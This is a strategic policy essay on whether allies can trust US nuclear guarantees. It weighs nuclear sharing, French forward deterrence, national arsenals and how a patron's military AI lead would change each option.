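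Poland should be wary of accepting nuclear bombs in place of soldiers. Fuhrmann and Sechser's 2014 study of the years 1950 to 2000 found that such bombs add little to the protection a treaty gives. They argue that a leader who breaks a public promise suffers for it afterwards, whereas the money spent deploying a bomb is gone whether or not the leader keeps the promise. The study can't rule out that patrons sent bombs to the most threatened allies, which would make the bombs look less effective than they were. Still, the evidence is better for forces that can stop an invasion.

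### Three keys instead of one

NATO's shared bombs are useless if the American president refuses to release them. In *The Broken Nuclear Umbrella*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Lind and Press address this problem. They warn that vulnerable allies may rush to build nuclear arsenals if Washington doesn't reform its guarantees, according to *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026), a notice from their institute, the Dickey Center. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that they want three countries, instead of only the United States, to supply and control NATO's shared warheads in Europe. Britain and France would each add a few dozen warheads, which they would control in peacetime but could hand to allies in a crisis.

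Suppose each of the three governments had a 20 percent chance of releasing its weapons. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. But they would face the same crisis and fear the same Russian missiles, and if all three always decided alike, the chance would still be 20 percent. The plan therefore works best if London and Paris see the danger differently from Washington, as they might if Russia were advancing through Poland.

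Britain's nuclear force is less independent of the United States than France's. The Stimson Center points out that the British force depends heavily on American technology, so a quarrel with Washington could eventually weaken it.

### France as a second patron

President Emmanuel Macron made his own offer on 2 March 2026, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base. He called it *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. French fighters armed with nuclear missiles could spread out to allied bases, and allies could support French nuclear exercises with conventional forces. Leroux and Smolchenko (2026) reported in *France to boost nuclear arsenal, could deploy atomic weapons to European allies* that France would also add to its arsenal of about 290 warheads and stop publishing the total.

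Eight countries joined at first. By October there were ten, according to Hindustan Times' *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*: Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Greece, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Italy declined, and the three Baltic states, which have the most to fear from Russia, are not included. Some members have set limits. Finland doesn't plan to have nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime. AFP's *Europe reacts to Macron's atomic offer* (2026) reports that Denmark has ruled out French bombs on its territory and its prime minister mainly wanted better access to information and decisions.

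France has not promised to defend any of them with nuclear weapons. Macron said he was not offering a guarantee "in the strict sense of the term" and that the French president alone would decide on nuclear use, according to Defense News' *Macron opens door to deploying French nuclear forces to European allies* (2026). He said France's vital interests extend beyond its borders but did not say how far. A minister from a participating country said France would let allies take part in its deterrent exactly as much as the United States does, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

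Ford (2026), a former American arms control official, argues in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that French nuclear doctrine is unsuited to protecting other countries. He asks why France would risk Paris for Tallinn when de Gaulle doubted that America would risk its own cities for Europe. He adds that France rejects limited nuclear strikes, apart from a single "final warning", so a French president would have few choices between doing nothing and starting a catastrophe. Sending French aircraft abroad may mainly help them survive an attack on their home bases. Ford thinks Europe could build a force better suited to defending allies, perhaps more quickly and cheaply than people expect.

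Others disagree about what Europe needs. Marcuz (2026), in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, says that France means to complement the American guarantee, which is much easier than replacing it. Desmaele and Cooper (2026), in *A hole in the nuclear umbrella*, see conventional attacks on Russian nuclear forces as a way for Europeans to manage escalation. Europe would then not need new kinds of warhead, but Russia might fear losing its missiles and disperse or fire them early, as it might if it feared American AI.

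French officials argue that France has a larger stake in its neighbours than the United States does, because it is closer and trades more with them. That is plausible, but France is smaller and would be easier to destroy. If France put V at 8, C at 2 and L at 150, its tolerable risk would be 4 percent, the same as for the patron without an AI lead in the earlier example. A second patron could still help by giving Moscow another government to worry about. But France's promise may not last either, since the country elects a new president in 2027 and Marine Le Pen's party might win. French and American signals could also conflict in a crisis. *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (Stokes, 2026) calls for close coordination between Paris and NATO to reduce that danger.

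### A bomb of one's own

Lind and Press think only a South Korean nuclear arsenal would fully solve the problem, because South Korea would then decide for itself whether to retaliate. South Korea already has suitable aircraft and submarines to deliver the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and they think North Korea's arsenal easily qualifies.

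South Koreans are less determined to build a nuclear bomb than polls suggest. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, cites a 2024 poll in which 66 percent supported building one, but support fell sharply when follow-up surveys mentioned sanctions. Lind and Press report that only about a third of South Korean experts and officials were in favour, though half said an "America First" government in Washington would change their minds. Chun (2026), in *Korea must help reinforce nuclear umbrella*, takes Lind and Press's diagnosis seriously but wants Seoul to strengthen the American guarantee.

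The most dangerous time would be before the arsenal was ready. Betts (2025) warns that an enemy might attack during this period because waiting would leave it facing a nuclear opponent. Suppose building the arsenal takes three years and adds 2 percentage points a year to the risk of war, or 6 points in all. If the finished arsenal then cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would take twelve years to offset the risk added during construction. If the patron's protection limited that added risk to half a point a year, it would take three years.

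The patron might refuse to give that protection. In the 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons programme, and American pressure made him end it. Lind and Press now expect Washington to reluctantly support a firm South Korean decision to build nuclear weapons, to avoid losing the alliance. They admit that the decision would be a gamble for Seoul.

A small arsenal may also fail to survive an attack. In the earlier example, an adversary with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher had a 0.6 percent chance of destroying all 100, but it would have a 60 percent chance of destroying a force of ten. South Korea could make its arsenal difficult for North Korea to destroy by keeping the weapons in many vaults and eventually on submarines. Poland would face Russia's much larger arsenal and, as Glavcom notes, has neither suitable submarines nor enough nuclear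 material to build a force quickly.

### The case for keeping the umbrella

Defenders of the American guarantee accept that it looks weaker but think allies would be worse off without it. The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken* says the United States still keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, has no plan to remove them, and remains active in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Each new nuclear state would add a government that could start a nuclear war and a command system that could fail. The Bulwark's *America’s Nuclear Umbrella Is Open and Must Stay Open* adds that Europe has no substitute, since Britain built its force mainly to deter attacks on Britain.

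The record is also good. No NATO member has faced an attempted conquest of its home territory since joining, and neither have Japan and South Korea since they signed their treaties. Fuhrmann and Sechser's results suggest that the treaties are part of the reason. But for most of that time North Korea could not reach American cities, so South Korea can infer less about the future from the North's past restraint.

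The defenders disagree about how to repair the guarantee. Peters and Keay (2026), in *Flexible Response 2.0*, want a stronger American nuclear force based in Europe. Albessard (2026) thinks that a nuclear build-up would make crises with Russia and China more dangerous, and that the main problem is the fear of abandonment, which recent American policy has made worse. If allies doubt that an American president cares enough about defending them, Albessard has the better argument, because more nuclear weapons would not make a president care more about Estonia. If they mainly fear that the president's only options would be surrender and all-out nuclear war, Peters and Keay have a point.

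Daalder describes a meeting in 2026 at which none of the senior European diplomats present raised a hand when asked whether they still believed the United States would defend them. A show of hands among colleagues is poor evidence of what governments believe, but it suggests that diplomats now feel able to express doubt openly. He proposes a new bargain in which Europeans, led by Britain and France, take more responsibility for nuclear deterrence while trying to keep the Americans involved. The Norwegian institute NUPI also recommends pursuing several options at once, because each has flaws. That makes sense for Europe as a whole, though a small country could not afford them all.

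### How an AI lead changes the choices

Most of these proposals assume that the patron's cities remain exposed to attack. The table shows how the proposals' value might change if an AI lead made the patron safer.

| Choice | Conventional lead | Damage-limiting lead | Disarming lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Does little about the president's fear | Could restrain a bolder patron | Could restrain the patron, if it still listens |
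| Foreign troops | Useful if they help stop an invasion | Useful, and the patron is more likely to reinforce them | Mainly evidence that the patron cares |
| Nuclear sharing | Most useful | Less needed, and the bases become bigger targets | Of little use |
| Second patron | Useful, but just as exposed to attack | Weaker than the first patron's guarantee | Insurance if the first patron leaves |
| National arsenal | Strongest answer to doubt, if it survives | Less needed, but the patron could protect its construction | Insurance if the patron leaves |

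A patron that replaced a brigade with drones would have fewer soldiers at risk and could have a less visible presence, which allies might see as a step towards leaving. If Musgrave and Ward are right, the ally loses little by having fewer Americans in danger, provided the drones fight at least as well as the soldiers they replace and the patron can't withdraw them quickly.

Nuclear sharing gives an ally influence only while the shared bombs matter to the outcome of a war. If a war depended on finding missile launchers and intercepting any missiles that survived, the patron's satellites, software and interceptors would decide it. An ally hosting a few bombs would have no say over those systems. Hosting the bombs might also leave it worse off, because an adversary afraid of a disarming strike would expect the ally's bomb-carrying aircraft to take part.

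Starting a national nuclear arsenal becomes harder as AI improves. A patron that could track an adversary's mobile missiles could probably detect an ally's secret nuclear programme too, and it could threaten to cut off the satellite data and software that the ally's conventional forces relied on. The adversary might also find the programme sooner, even with models a few years behind the best. An ally that wanted the option of a bomb would therefore have a reason to decide early, and might have to take the risks of building one before it knew whether it needed one.

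### How a patron could tie its own hands

A patron could make its guarantee more believable by making it harder to abandon. It could publish the conditions for releasing shared bombs, so that a president who refused to release them would visibly break a promise. It could also station forces that take months to remove. Neither step would force a president to fight, but both would make it harder to stand aside quietly.

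Giving allies a part in military AI might bind the patron more tightly. NATO's fleet of radar aircraft, which the allies own jointly and fly with mixed crews, is a modest precedent. During the Libyan war of 2011, Germany withdrew its crew members because it opposed the intervention, and other countries had to replace them. The joint crews therefore gave Germany some influence but not a veto.

A similar arrangement for AI could work in two ways. The patron could let the ally run a copy of its targeting software on the ally's own computers, so that the ally could keep fighting if the patron withdrew. The patron could also build its own warning network around allied sensors and data centres, which would raise V because losing the ally would leave the patron partly blind.

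In the earlier example, a patron with a conventional lead and its own chip plants had a V of 2.6 and a tolerable risk of 2.1 percent. If dependence on the ally's sensors added 1 to V, the tolerable risk would rise to 3.1 percent, and the patron would fight if the actual risk were 3 percent.

The patron would have good reasons to refuse. An adversary could steal software from a poorly guarded allied computer, and a quarrel with one government could disable part of the patron's defences. The ally would also become a more attractive target. A patron with a decisive lead would gain little by making itself dependent on allies again. Allies should therefore ask for such arrangements while the patron still needs their factories and territory.

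### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on why the ally doubts the guarantee. South Korea could reasonably worry most about North Korean missiles aimed at Los Angeles, and Estonia about whether an American president cares enough to defend it. Japan might worry more about the radars on its own soil. An ally with several of these problems may face a trade-off, since hosting more of the patron's equipment can give the patron a greater stake in the ally's defense but also make the ally a bigger target.

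| Problem | Try first | If that fails | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stake: the patron may not care enough | Make the patron depend on the ally, and build a conventional defence the ally controls | Find a second patron, or consider a national arsenal | More of the patron's bombs |
| High risk: the patron fears nuclear retaliation | Improve conventional defence, and seek nuclear sharing with agreed release conditions | Add British or French weapons, or build an arsenal that could survive an attack | Friendly statements and small tripwire forces |
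| Uncovered ally: the shield protects only the patron | Buy regional interceptors, and agree which places they will protect | Disperse and harden likely targets | A better shield over the patron |
| Exposed ally: the patron's forces attract attacks | Seek a say over operations from its soil, and press the patron to leave the adversary's nuclear forces alone | Move or close the most dangerous sites | Hosting nuclear weapons |
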